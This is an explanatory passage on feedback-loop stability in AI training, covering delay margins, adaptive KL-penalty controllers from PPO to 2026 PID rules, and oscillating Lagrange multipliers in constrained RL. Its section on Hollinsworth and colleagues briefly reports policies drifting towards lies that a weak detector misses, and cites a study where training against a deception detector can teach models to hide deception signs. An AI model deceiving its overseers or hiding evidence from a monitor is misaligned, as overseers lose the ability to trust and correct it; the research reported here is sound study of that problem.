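Most real loops have more parts than this one and would be laborious to solve from scratch, so engineers study how a loop responds to a regular swing. They express the delay as a share of the swing's cycle, with a full cycle equal to 360°, and call the resulting angle the phase lag. A delay of 5 updates is a phase lag of 18° in a 100-update cycle, 90° in a 20-update cycle, and 180° in a 10-update cycle. The course notes *Delay and delay margin* show that a pure delay τ leaves the height of a swing unchanged and adds a phase lag of ωτ radians, where ω is the swing's angular frequency, so the same delay produces a larger phase lag in faster swings.

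Feedback works because the correction opposes the error. A lag of 180° turns peaks into troughs, so a correction that arrives with that much lag adds to the error. The delay doesn't have to supply all 180°, because other parts of the loop also cause lag. In the simple loop, the error is the running total of past corrections, and a running total peaks a quarter of a cycle after its input does. In a bath whose tap and drain alternate, for example, the water is highest when the inflow has just stopped, not when it is strongest. That quarter cycle is 90° of lag, so the delay needs to add only another 90° to reach 180°.

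The size of the returning swing matters too. In the simple loop, a swing of frequency ω comes back multiplied by k/ω, because a slow swing gives the corrections longer to add up. Swings slower than ω = k come back larger, and faster ones come back smaller. The frequency at which a swing comes back at its original size is the crossover frequency. The phase margin, as *Stability margins* defines it, is the extra lag that the loop can take at that frequency before the total reaches 180°. The delay margin follows directly:

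delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. The simple loop has a phase margin of 90°, or π/2, and a crossover frequency of k, so its delay margin is π/(2k). This agrees with the limit found by substitution. With a gain of 0.1 per update, the margin is 15.7 updates.

*Delay and delay margin* gives the example of a loop with a phase margin of about 100° (1.75 radians) and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of 3.49 seconds. Raising the gain tenfold moves the crossover frequency to about 5 radians per second and lowers the phase margin to about 85°. The delay margin falls to 0.296 seconds, about one-twelfth as long, so a controller with higher gain needs fresher readings. The notes also describe a loop with gain so low that every oscillation comes back smaller than it started. That loop has no crossover frequency,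 and no delay can make it unstable unless someone raises the gain.

### A loop with no delay margin

Some loops have no room for delay at all. Suppose that the controller adds up past errors, and that the system in turn adds up whatever the controller does. The equation is then

x''(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

where x'' is the rate at which x' itself changes. The standard rule for a Lagrange multiplier produces a loop of this kind when the policy responds gradually to λ. Without a delay, the equation also describes a weight bouncing on a spring with no friction, which swings for ever at a constant size.

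Each running total adds 90° of lag, so the two together use up the full 180°. The phase margin and the delay margin are therefore both zero.

The effect of a small delay is easy to work out. Over a short time, x(t − τ) is roughly x(t) − τ · x'(t), so the equation becomes approximately

x''(t) = −k · x(t) + kτ · x'(t)

The delay adds a term with the opposite sign to friction, so it pushes along with the motion x' instead of opposing it, and the swings grow in proportion to e^(kτt/2). If a full cycle takes 100 seconds, a one-second delay makes each swing about 22% bigger than the one a cycle earlier, and the swings double in size in three and a half cycles.

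Real friction can cancel this growth. With a light friction term −c · x'(t), the loop stays stable up to a delay of roughly c/k. A loop that oscillates only mildly when its readings are prompt may therefore be close to instability, because it has little friction to offset a delay.

### Turning other lags into delay

The delay margin applies to pure delay, but training code also measures infrequently and averages its readings, both of which add lag. Engineers approximate each lag as a delay in seconds or updates and add them up.

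If a controller measures every T updates and relies on each reading until the next, the reading's age runs from zero to T and averages T/2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Digital Control Basics* (2010) gives this average as the effective delay of sampling. Waiting until the end of the interval to act on a reading can add as much as another T, so the total delay is between T/2 and 3T/2. The lectures recommend about 15 measurements per cycle of the fastest oscillation the loop has to control, which keeps the phase lag from sampling to about 12°.

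Even a small lag can have a noticeable effect. MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* (2012) runs a controller designed for continuous readings on readings taken 0.025 seconds apart. This adds an effective delay of half the interval, which is only 7.2° of phase lag at the crossover frequency, but the overshoot rises from 24.6% to 32.1%. The lecture then redesigns the controller to account for the extra 7.2°.

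A moving average that gives newer readings more weight adds a delay of about its time constant, which is roughly the mean age of the readings in it. For the average in *Pixelis*, that is about nine readings. If a run measured KL only once every ten updates, the same average would add a delay of about 90 updates. A plain average over the last N readings adds a delay of about N/2 readings.

Skogestad's rule combines these delays and lags into one effective delay. It adds the true delay, half the sampling interval, half of the largest time constant that the simplified model leaves out, and the full value of the smaller ones it leaves out. He counts only half of the largest to avoid being too cautious, because averaging does less harm than a pure delay of the same length. Averaging shrinks fast swings as well as delaying them, and it never adds more than 90° of phase lag.

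Treating a moving average as extra delay gives a reasonable estimate of the gain at which oscillation starts, but far too low an estimate of the gain at which the swings begin to grow. For example, if the step-by-step loop has a delay of 4 updates and a moving average that keeps 0.9 of its old value, counting the average in full gives an effective delay of 4 + 9 + ½ = 13.5 updates. The formulas for pure delay then put the largest gain without oscillation at 0.027 and the stability limit at 0.116, while solving the full equations gives 0.022 and 0.265. Averaging still lowers the stability limit, which would be 0.347 for the same loop without it.

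### When the delay keeps changing

So far the delay has been fixed. In asynchronous training it varies, and so does the age of any reading that the controller holds between measurements. It seems natural to assume that a loop is safe if it is stable at every delay that can occur. Louisell (2001), in *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay*, proves otherwise with this loop:

x'(t) = −x(t) − 1.5 · x(t − h)

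In Louisell's example, the error shrinks partly on its own, without delay, and partly through a correction delayed by h. The delay margin formula gives a limit of about 2.06 for h, and Louisell proves that the loop is stable at every fixed delay from 0 to 2.05. He then varies the delay in a sawtooth pattern, where it grows steadily from zero to a peak, drops back to zero and repeats. The loop is unstable if the peak is between 1.61 and 2.05.

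This sawtooth occurs when a controller takes a fresh reading at regular intervals and holds it in between. Suppose the interval is 2 and the reading at the start of an interval is 1. The controller pushes with a constant strength of 1.5 until the next reading. After time s the error is 2.5 · e^(−s) − 1.5, so at the end of the interval it is −1.16. The next interval takes it to 1.35 and the one after that to −1.57. The error changes sign and grows by 16% over each interval.

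With a fixed delay of 2, the same loop settles, even though its readings are always at least as old as in the sawtooth case and are twice as old on average. It settles because the delayed reading still follows the error as it changes, so the controller reduces its correction gradually, whereas a controller that holds a reading applies the same correction until the interval ends.

The example also shows where the half-interval rule fails. The rule treats sampling at intervals of 2 as a delay of 1, which is well within the margin, but sampling this slowly gives fewer than three readings per cycle at the crossover frequency, far short of the recommended 15. The staleness in Song and colleagues' training runs followed the same sawtooth pattern.

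Louisell shows that the loop is still unstable if the delay falls back to zero quickly but continuously, rather than in a sudden drop. He proves that a stable loop stays stable if the delay's average rate of change is small enough, though he admits that the bound on that rate is hard to calculate in practice. He also describes a different loop that is unstable at every fixed delay but becomes stable when the delay varies in the right way.

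Random variation in the delay may do less harm than a regular pattern. Giladi and colleagues calculated the stability limit for delays drawn at random from a flat or bell-shaped distribution and found that the safe learning rate was still inversely proportional to the average delay.

Adjusting the gain to the current delay doesn't always help either. *Delay-adaptive step-sizes for asynchronous learning* (2022) considers an optimiser whose step size is proportional to 1/(delay + a constant), so it takes smaller steps when its information is older. Using the largest possible delay in this formula is a standard safe choice, but using the current delay can make the optimiser diverge, even on a problem as simple as f(x) = x²/2. The paper also gives a more careful rule that guarantees convergence.

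### How far this applies to training

All of these limits come from linear equations, in which doubling the error doubles the correction. A training run is only approximately linear, and only while it stays close to its target. Past the stability limit, the swings in a linear loop grow without bound, but in a real loop something usually stops them from growing. Bertram shows this with an animal population whose growth slows in response to its size some time earlier. When the growth rate multiplied by the delay is 1, the swings die out. When it is 2, past the limit of 1.571, the population settles into a lasting cycle about five times as long as the delay. In a training run, λ can't fall below zero, which could also limit the swings. So swings of constant size in a penalty don't show that the loop is exactly at its limit, because it may be well past it.

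The limits also don't cover large errors. A loop that recovers from small disturbances can still fail to recover from a large one, for instance if the policy has moved so far that the penalty no longer affects it in the same way.

Noise in the readings can also cause swings. Suppose that each reading in the step-by-step loop with no delay has an independent random error. The true value then varies around the target with a variance k/(2 − k) times that of the error, where k is the gain. This ratio is a ninth at a gain of 0.2, 1 at a gain of 1, and 19 at a gain of 1.9, even though all three gains are below the stability limit of 2. A loop close to its limit can therefore swing throughout a run because noise keeps restarting the oscillation.

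Engineers allow for such uncertainty by staying well below the limit. For a fast but robust response, Skogestad recommends a gain that gives kτ = 0.5 in the simple loop. The gain or the delay could then be about three times larger than expected before the swings began to grow. In a training run, this allowance may not last, because k depends on how strongly the policy responds to the penalty, which changes as the policy learns. If the response becomes twice as strong, the delay margin halves even though the controller is unchanged.

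## How does an adaptive KL penalty behave when its reading lags?

Two early rules for adjusting β behave very differently when readings are late. The rule in the original PPO paper makes large corrections and needs prompt readings. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used a rule that makes small corrections, but it can overshoot even with prompt readings because the drift it controls builds up over the whole run.

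### Doubling and halving

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gave two ways to keep a policy from changing too much at once. One is PPO's cap on the importance ratio. The other is a penalty on the KL between the policy at the start and at the end of each round, where a round means several passes over one batch. After the round, the code compares this KL with a target and sets β for the next round:

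- If the KL is below target / 1.5, it halves β.
- If the KL is above target × 1.5, it doubles β.
- Otherwise it leaves β alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same while the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues wanted an adjustable penalty because no single β works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, since the policy's behaviour changes as it learns. They chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the exact values mattered little. The starting β also mattered little, because the rule could change it eightfold in three rounds. They rarely saw a round whose KL was far from the target.

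Such large corrections are workable because every round starts from a KL of zero. The reading depends mainly on the β just used, so a bad value does most of its harm within one round.

A late reading can make this rule overshoot and oscillate. Suppose that doubling β halves a round's KL, and that the KL has been steady at twice the target. With a prompt reading, the code doubles β once and the next round is on target. If the reading is one round late, the code doubles β, which brings the KL to the target, but then acts on the old reading and doubles β again, so the KL falls to half the target. The KL then repeats a six-round cycle of ½, ½, 1, 2, 2 and 1 times the target indefinitely. Measured in log β, the rule has a gain of 1 because it removes the whole error in one step. A gain of 1 is exactly the stability limit for a delay of one update.

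If the policy is very responsive, the KL could oscillate even without a delay. If doubling β cut the KL to a quarter, a KL of 1.8 times the target would drop to 0.45 times the target, below the band. The code would then halve β, and the KL would return to 1.8 times the target. Large misses were rare in the experiments, which suggests that real policies responded more mildly.

### Small steps towards a fixed amount of drift

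Ziegler and colleagues measured KL from the frozen reference policy, not from the previous round's policy. Their rule is

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to stay between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1

The code updates β once per batch, which in the reported runs meant once every four policy updates. It clips errors at 20%, so β never changes by more than 2% per batch. With a target of 6 nats, a KL of 7.2 nats and a KL of 60 nats both raise β by 2%.

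This KL doesn't reset, because the reference policy never moves. Past drift disappears only as later updates pull the policy back.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the formula in OpenAI's released code, which replaces K with n/horizon, where n is the number of answers processed since the last change to β. For two tasks in which the policy continued a passage in a given style, the horizon was 10,000, the target was 6 nats and β started at 0.15. A batch of 1,024 answers gives n/horizon = 0.102, almost exactly the K in the paper. The answers were 24 tokens long, so the target allowed an average drift of 0.25 nats per token.

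Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller", but in the usual terminology it is integral control. A proportional controller would set log β according to the present error, so β would return to its starting value once the error was gone. This rule adds each error to log β instead. After T batches,

log β ≈ log(starting β) + K · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

So β depends on the whole history of errors, including errors from a stage of training that is over.

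### The start of training

At the first batch, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the KL is zero and the error is −100%, which the rule clips to −20%. β falls by 2% per batch for as long as the KL stays more than 20% below the target. After 100 such batches, β is about 13% of its starting value (0.98^100). The penalty is then weakest just as the KL reaches the target, and because clipping also limits increases to 2% per batch, β needs another 102 batches to return to its starting value.

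Control engineers call this windup. An integral controller keeps accumulating an error that the system can't remove any faster. KL is low at the start because the policy hasn't had time to move, not because the penalty is too strong.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that the scores also follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best policy for the penalised reward multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), which moves the bell curve up by 1/β without changing its width. The KL between two such curves is half the square of the distance between them, so

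KL at equilibrium = 1 / (2β²)

A target of 6 nats needs a β of 0.289. The code's starting value of 0.15 would eventually give 22 nats. In this model β has to rise, but the rule begins by lowering it.

Now suppose that each batch moves the policy's average score 2% of the way towards 1/β, so the policy takes about 50 batches to respond to a change. Applying the rule batch by batch, with no delay beyond the usual wait for the next batch, gives these results:

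| Batch | KL (nats) | β | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | β starts to fall |
| 25 | 6.0 | 0.092 | KL reaches the target, with β at its lowest |
| 60 | 16.2 | 0.178 | KL peaks |
| 127 | 6.0 | 0.628 | KL is back at the target, with β more than twice as high as it should be |
| 161 | 3.9 | 0.357 | KL reaches its lowest point after the peak |
| 196 | 6.0 | 0.196 | KL rises past the target again |
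| 217 | 7.4 | 0.263 | second, smaller peak |

The KL overshoots its target by 10 nats and takes about 100 batches to return. Starting β at 0.289 helps only partly, because the rule still lowers β while the KL is small, and the KL peaks at 11.3 nats. With β fixed at 0.289, the KL would climb smoothly towards 6 nats without passing it.

Late readings would make this worse. If the readings lag by five batches, they would still be below the target when the KL rises past it, so β would keep falling for about five more batches.

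The model probably exaggerates the peak. A β of 0.092 pulls the average score towards almost 11 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and a real reward model may not score any output that high. The response time of 50 batches is an assumption, and β would have longer to fall if the policy responded more slowly.

### How much delay the loop tolerates

The same model gives an estimate of the delay margin once the KL is close to its target. Let x be the fraction by which the KL exceeds the target, and b the fraction by which β exceeds its equilibrium value. Because the equilibrium KL is proportional to 1/β², a β that is 1% too high eventually makes the KL 2% too low. For small errors, and with time counted in batches,

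50 · x' = −x − 2b

b' = 0.1 · x

The first equation describes the policy, which takes 50 batches to respond, and the second describes the controller. Combining them gives

x'' = −0.02 · x' − 0.004 · x

This system behaves like a weight on a spring with light friction. If a developer raised the target by 10%, the KL would overshoot the new target by about 60% of the increase, or 6% of the old target. It would then oscillate around the new target with a period of about 100 batches. The phase margin is 18°, or 0.314 radians, and the crossover frequency is 0.0617 radians per batch, so the delay margin is 5.1 batches. With four policy updates per batch, that is about 20 updates.

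These figures treat training as continuous, but in the actual procedure a new β only takes effect from the next batch. Solving the equations step by step raises the overshoot to 67%, and the loop then tolerates at most four further batches of delay.

The assumed response time of 50 batches matters a great deal for the overshoot but hardly at all for the delay margin:

| Time the policy takes to respond (batches) | Overshoot | Period of the swings (batches) | Delay margin (batches) |
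|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 47 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 60% | 101 | 5.1 |
| 250 | 80% | 223 | 5.0 |

The delay margin is roughly the ratio of damping to restoring force. A slower policy reduces both by the same factor, so it barely changes the margin, which is about 1/(2K). In the released code, K is n/horizon, where n is the batch size, so the margin is about half the horizon, or 5,000 answers, for any batch size. OpenAI's code lowers the policy's learning rate to zero over the run, so the policy should respond more slowly towards the end, and any swings should be longer and die out more slowly.

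A lag of five batches is well within the range found in asynchronous training. If a system sent out a new version after every batch and adjusted β from answers eight versions old, this loop would be unstable. A moving average that keeps 0.9 of its old value at each batch would also destabilise the loop, even if every reading were prompt.

A lower gain would remove the overshoot but make the controller very slow to correct large errors. In the 50-batch loop, K would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.0025. With the clipping still at 20%, β could then change by only 0.05% per batch, so halving it would take nearly 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 batches in a whole run on the style tasks.

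### What clipping does to an unstable loop

When the delay exceeds the delay margin, clipping keeps the swings in KL from growing without limit. The controller treats any deviation of more than 20% from the target as 20%, so its response shrinks relative to the swing as the swing grows. This lowers the effective gain, and the swings stop growing once the gain falls to the stability limit.

With a total delay of ten batches, about twice the margin, the highest stable K is about 0.052, roughly half the actual value. If the swing is treated as a sine wave, a standard approximation, the effective gain falls by half when the KL swings about 48% either side of its target. With a target of 6 nats, the KL would cycle between roughly 3 and 9 nats about every 145 batches. This is a rough estimate, because the equations assume small errors.

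A developer might not recognise such a cycle as instability, because the KL stays within bounds, its average is close to the target and β never jumps. But the policy would spend nearly half the run further from the reference policy than intended.

### A spike in OpenAI's rule

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models and software, rebuilt OpenAI's training code and closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks, but it first had to track down a difference in the optimiser. OpenAI's code used the TensorFlow software library, and the rebuilt version used PyTorch. Both libraries include Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant. In PyTorch's version, the constant is effectively much smaller early in training (about 30 times smaller at the first update with Adam's usual settings), so the first steps can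 be larger.

Hugging Face found that after two passes over the first batch, PyTorch's Adam had moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL, as TensorFlow's Adam had. The largest increase in any token's probability was 1.8-fold with PyTorch's version and 1.2-fold with TensorFlow's. The choice of Adam made little difference to the final results of a small GPT-2 model, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced much bigger KL spikes, especially on the task that rewarded positive sentiment. In one run the KL reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target.

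The optimiser caused the spike, and the controller could do little about it. At 17.5 nats the error was 192%, but clipping limited the rise in β to 2% in one batch, when it would otherwise have been 19%. The peak is close to the 16 nats in the model above, but windup can't be the main explanation, because the spikes were much smaller when the same controller was used with TensorFlow's Adam.

Hugging Face also found that a small measurement error can look like a control problem. The code has to divide the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, before calculating probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL rose faster than expected and the model performed worse.

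### PID control in 2026

Two projects from 2026 replaced OpenAI's rule with PID control. Both aim for a KL of 0.15, but their controllers work differently.

*Pixelis* keeps the formula that multiplies β and adds two terms:

new β = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · Δe)

Here e is the error in the smoothed KL, I is the running total of e, limited to ±5, and Δe is the change in e since the last update. The rule also keeps β between 0.001 and 100.

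Because the formula multiplies β, each term is integrated once more than its name suggests. The "proportional" term accumulates in log β, so it acts as integral control, as in Ziegler and colleagues' rule. The "integral" term is summed twice, which adds another 90° of phase lag. Only the "derivative" term makes log β follow the present error, so it acts as proportional control. The code leaves this term out for the first 100 updates to avoid a sudden jump.

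The rule also changes β much faster than OpenAI's does. *Pixelis* recommends dividing the error by the target when switching between models. With the error in that form, a KL that stays near zero would cut β by 55% per update from the fifth update on, and a KL that stays at twice the target would raise β by 55% per update. Even without the smoothing, these gains are stable in the linear model above only if the policy responds to β within about seven updates.

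*Pixelis* reports gains chosen to keep overshoot below 10% and rise time (the time taken to approach the target) below 200 steps. If the gains achieve this, the policy probably responds to β much faster than the model's 50 batches, or the limits on β and I contain the swings.

The choice of reference policy for the KL may be part of the explanation. In its main reinforcement learning phase, *Pixelis* measures KL from a frozen policy. In a later phase, where the model keeps learning from unlabelled test questions, it measures KL from a slow moving average of the policy, which keeps 0.99 of its old value at each update. Old drift gradually disappears from that reading, so it falls somewhere between PPO's KL and OpenAI's. Over 8,000 updates in the later phase, the median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19. Without KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This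 is good evidence for having some control, but it doesn't compare the PID rule with a simpler one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used PID control to set β directly, not to multiply it. With e as the KL minus 0.15, and assuming the usual sum of the three terms, their rule is

β = 5 · e + 0.01 · (sum of past errors) + 50 · (smoothed rise in KL)

with a minimum of 0.05. The proportional term does most of the work. A KL of 0.18 adds 0.15 to β at once. The integral term would need 500 updates at that KL to add as much, and a whole run had only about 430. Since the proportional term disappears when the error does, this controller doesn't have OpenAI's problem of a penalty that reflects mainly the past.

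The derivative term is weaker than its gain of 50 suggests because, to remove noise, the code smooths the changes in KL with a moving average that keeps 0.99 of its old value at each step. The result is one hundredth of the difference between the present KL and its recent average. Multiplied by 50, that is half the difference, so a sudden jump of 0.1 nats adds 0.05 to β through the derivative term and 0.5 through the proportional term. The derivative term acts only when the smoothed KL is rising. The code removes negative values after smoothing because removing them before would count every random rise and ignore every random fall, which would keep β too high.

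The policy trained on answers that were one update old, so the delay was short. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the KL stayed close to its target "without oscillation or overshoot". For one 8-billion-parameter model, they also list the values that β took in five runs, which differed in how many lies a lie detector caught when it helped to label the training data.

| Share of lies detected | Median β | Mean β | Lowest β | Highest β |
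|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

β stayed fairly steady in four runs, but in the first run it reached 7.76, about 60 times its median. If the formula above is right, the KL must have jumped to about 1.6 nats, ten times its target. A single high value in 430 updates would raise the mean by only 0.02, so the large gap between the mean and the median suggests that β stayed high for several updates. This run had the weakest detector, so the policy could gain the most reward by drifting towards lies that the detector missed.

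The spike also shows a controller reacting strongly. This controller could raise β from 0.13 to 7.76 in a single update and lower it again just as quickly, while OpenAI's rule would have taken more than 200 batches to raise it that far. With a longer delay, a response this strong could have arrived after the KL had already come back down.

### Adaptive and fixed penalties compared

An adaptive penalty is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than a well-chosen fixed β. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

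| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | KL targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Capped importance ratio | caps of 10%, 20% and 30% | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Neither | – | −0.39 |

Some limit on the size of each round's change was essential, but the best adaptive penalty beat the best fixed one by only 0.02. The cap on the importance ratio did better than both at two of its three settings. It also avoids lag between rounds, because it acts on each probability during the update instead of relying on a controller to react to an earlier reading. But this test concerns KL from the previous policy, so it provides little evidence about controlling drift over a whole run.

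In a comparison that does concern total drift, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Llama models with a fixed β instead of PID control. The final KL varied with model size and was higher when the detector was weaker, but the rates of undetected deception were very close to those with PID control. In this experiment, controlling the KL accurately did little to make the models more honest.

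Hollinsworth and colleagues, like Ziegler and colleagues, adopted a controller to make runs comparable, not because a fixed β proved unsafe. Neither comparison varied the delay, so neither shows whether a fixed β would work better when readings are late. A fixed β can't oscillate because of late readings, but it also can't adjust if the policy starts to drift faster.

### Training without a KL penalty

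Some developers avoid the problem of a lagging reading by leaving the KL penalty out, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments on asynchronous training. One likely reason is that, as Hollinsworth and colleagues observe, learning from human preferences is becoming a smaller part of training because training on tasks with checkable answers has been so successful. A program that checks the result of a maths problem is less likely than a reward model to become unreliable as the policy drifts, so there is less need for a penalty.

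Even when the reward does come from a reward model, the penalty can have a drawback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that holding a policy close to its starting point can block real improvements as well as harmful changes. Its method has no KL penalty and instead adds a bonus to the reward to allow for errors in the reward model. The size of the bonus depends on a setting for how large those errors might be. In the main experiment, the method reached a peak score of 1.43 from a stricter judge not used in training, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO.

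A KL penalty can still be useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues that penalised models whenever a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Training this way can teach a model to hide the signs instead of being honest, but a strong enough KL penalty prevented that in the study.

Dropping the penalty does not always remove the feedback loop. In one version of the regret method, the code uses the measured KL to adjust the allowance for reward errors during training, so a late KL reading would affect the reward through that allowance instead of through β.

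## Why do Lagrange multipliers oscillate, and what does delay add?

The ordinary rule for a Lagrange multiplier adds up past errors, as OpenAI's rule for β does, so it also tends to overshoot. With a cost limit d and a gain α, the rule is

new λ = λ + α · (cost − d)

λ keeps rising until the cost has come down to the limit. The error is then zero but λ is at its highest, so the cost carries on falling. λ shrinks until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it is too low to hold the cost there.

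The drone in Bista's textbook can illustrate this. Flying earns 2.4 more reward than hovering but adds 1.2 to the cost. The cost limit is 0.8, halfway between the cost of always hovering and that of always flying, so the best permitted policy flies half the time.

Suppose each update changes the probability of flying by 0.01 · (2.4 − 1.2λ) and λ by 0.1 · (cost − 0.8). The drone starts with the ideal policy, but λ starts at 1. This penalty is too weak, so the drone flies more often, the cost passes the limit and λ starts to climb. Treating the changes as continuous gives a cycle of about 166 updates. The probability of flying swings between 18% and 82%, λ between 1 and 3, and the cost between 0.42 and 1.18. The swings never shrink, even though every reading is accurate and immediate. The cost averages exactly 0.8 over a full cycle, so a developer who checked only the average would think the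 drone was obeying the limit.

### A weight on a spring

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the mathematics of these swings while looking for a way to make neural networks obey constraints. Let x be the state of the network, f(x) the quantity to minimise (for a trained policy, minus the reward), and g(x) the violation, which should be zero. Their method changes x and λ together:

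x' = −f'(x) − λ · g'(x)

λ' = α · g(x)

Here a prime on x or λ means its rate of change over time, and f' and g' are slopes. Platt and Barr used α = 1, and Stooke and colleagues added the adjustable gain. Taking the rate of change of the first equation and replacing λ' with α · g(x) gives

x'' + A · x' + α · g(x) · g'(x) = 0, with A = f''(x) + λ · g''(x)

This is the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. The constraint acts as the spring, pulling x back towards g = 0. The friction A comes from curvature, which is how quickly the slopes of f and g change as x moves. A reward with diminishing returns has this kind of curvature, because each further step in the same direction adds less reward than the one before.

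As with a real weight, the total energy shows whether the motion dies out. This is the sum of the kinetic energy, ½(x')², and the spring energy, ½α · g², and it changes at the rate −A · (x')². If A is positive, the energy falls and x settles where the constraint holds. If A is zero, the energy stays constant and x oscillates forever. The drone has no friction (A = 0) because its reward and its cost are both linear in the probability of flying.

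Platt and Barr used the method to find a short route through a set of cities by pulling an elastic loop onto them. The function for the loop's length has curvature, so the loop settled. With 120 cities, its routes were about 6% longer than those from a slower standard method. Platt and Barr then tried to recover a code from a noisy signal. In this problem f is linear, and the network oscillated without damping. Adding a penalty proportional to the square of the violation damped the oscillation. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough, and any value from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

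A stronger constraint force, like a stronger spring, makes the swings faster. In a model with one variable and a linear constraint, oscillation begins when α exceeds A²/4. Above that threshold, the swings shrink at the same rate regardless of α. Platt and Barr report that their method converges more slowly as the constraint gets stronger. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes a physical circuit in which stronger constraint forces made a voltage oscillate around its target.

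In language-model training, a fixed KL penalty should damp oscillations somewhat, because it rises more steeply as the policy moves further from the reference policy. A run that uses a Lagrange multiplier without a KL penalty may therefore oscillate more.

### Why λ runs a quarter of a cycle behind

In one of Stooke and colleagues' runs, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, 90° out of phase. This shift is typical of a badly tuned integral controller, because a running total peaks a quarter of a cycle after its input. If the excess cost is sin(ωt), then λ varies as −(α/ω) · cos(ωt), which lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

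A late reading increases the shift. In a 40-update cycle, a delay of five updates adds 45°. This added shift would not appear in a log that records each cost only when it reaches the controller, because the logged cost curve would also be five updates late.

The running total also makes λ slow to rise. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that λ can't jump to the value it needs after a violation, and that the method adds no early penalty as the policy nears the limit. Suppose the drone always flies and λ starts at zero. The cost exceeds the limit by 0.6, so λ gains 0.06 per update and takes 33 updates to reach 2, where hovering becomes as attractive as flying. If the readings arrive ten updates late, this takes 43.

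### Adding a delay

Now let x be the excess cost itself. Without a penalty, reward pulls the policy towards some higher cost, and the policy approaches it at a rate a, so 1/a is the time the policy takes to respond. With readings that arrive τ late, the loop becomes

x''(t) + a · x'(t) + α · x(t − τ) = 0

Substituting x(t) = e^(st) gives s² + as + αe^(−sτ) = 0. After one trip around the loop, an oscillation of frequency ω is multiplied by α / (ω · √(ω² + a²)). The running total in λ delays it by 90°, and the policy's slow response delays it by a further arctan(ω/a). The delay margin is again the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency.

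When a = 1 and α = 1, the swing comes back at its original size at ω = 0.786. At that frequency the policy's lag is 38°, which brings the total lag to 128° and leaves a phase margin of 52°, or 0.905 radians. Dividing by 0.786 gives a delay margin of 1.15, in units of the policy's response time. The table repeats this calculation for a lower and a higher gain. It also gives the overshoot without delay after a change in the limit, as a share of that change.

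| Gain α | Overshoot with no delay | Phase margin | Delay margin | Delay margin if the policy takes 50 updates to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 76° | 5.5 | 274 updates |
| 1 | 16% | 52° | 1.15 | 58 updates |
| 4 | 44% | 28° | 0.26 | 13 updates |

Raising the gain 16-fold cuts the tolerable delay to about one-twentieth. In general, the tolerable delay lies between a/α and 1.57 times a/α, so once the gain is high, doubling the gain at least halves the tolerable delay.

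Delay makes the oscillations die out more slowly well before it reaches the margin. At α = 1 with no delay, each swing is 16% as large as the previous one in the opposite direction. A delay of 0.5 raises this to 45%, and a delay of 1.0 raises it to 87%. At 1.15, the swings no longer shrink.

With less friction, the system tolerates less delay. Keeping α at 1 and lowering a from 1 to 0.1 cuts the margin from 1.15 to 0.10, and lowering a to 0.01 cuts it to 0.01. At a = 0, which is the drone's case, the margin disappears. If λ reacts one update late, the drone's swings grow by about 13% each cycle. If it reacts ten updates late, they roughly triple each cycle until the drone is flying either always or never.

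A developer can estimate the margin from the oscillation. Suppose a run whose readings arrive promptly oscillates every 100 updates, and each peak in the excess cost is 60% as high as the last. In this model, a is then about 0.010 and α about 0.0040, so the loop stays stable only if the delay is below 2.6 updates. Moving the same run to an asynchronous system that accepts answers four updates old could make it unstable, even though the oscillation looks slow and harmless.

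### The Safety Gym experiments

The best evidence on real multipliers comes from the simulated robots that Stooke and colleagues trained in Safety Gym, a set of tasks from OpenAI. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each time the robot reaches its goal, a new goal appears at random. Hazards often lie in the way, so earning high reward conflicts with keeping cost low. Without a constraint, PPO far exceeded every limit.

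The main comparisons used four tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | point | 25 |
| CarButton1 | car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Doggo | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | Doggo | 200 |

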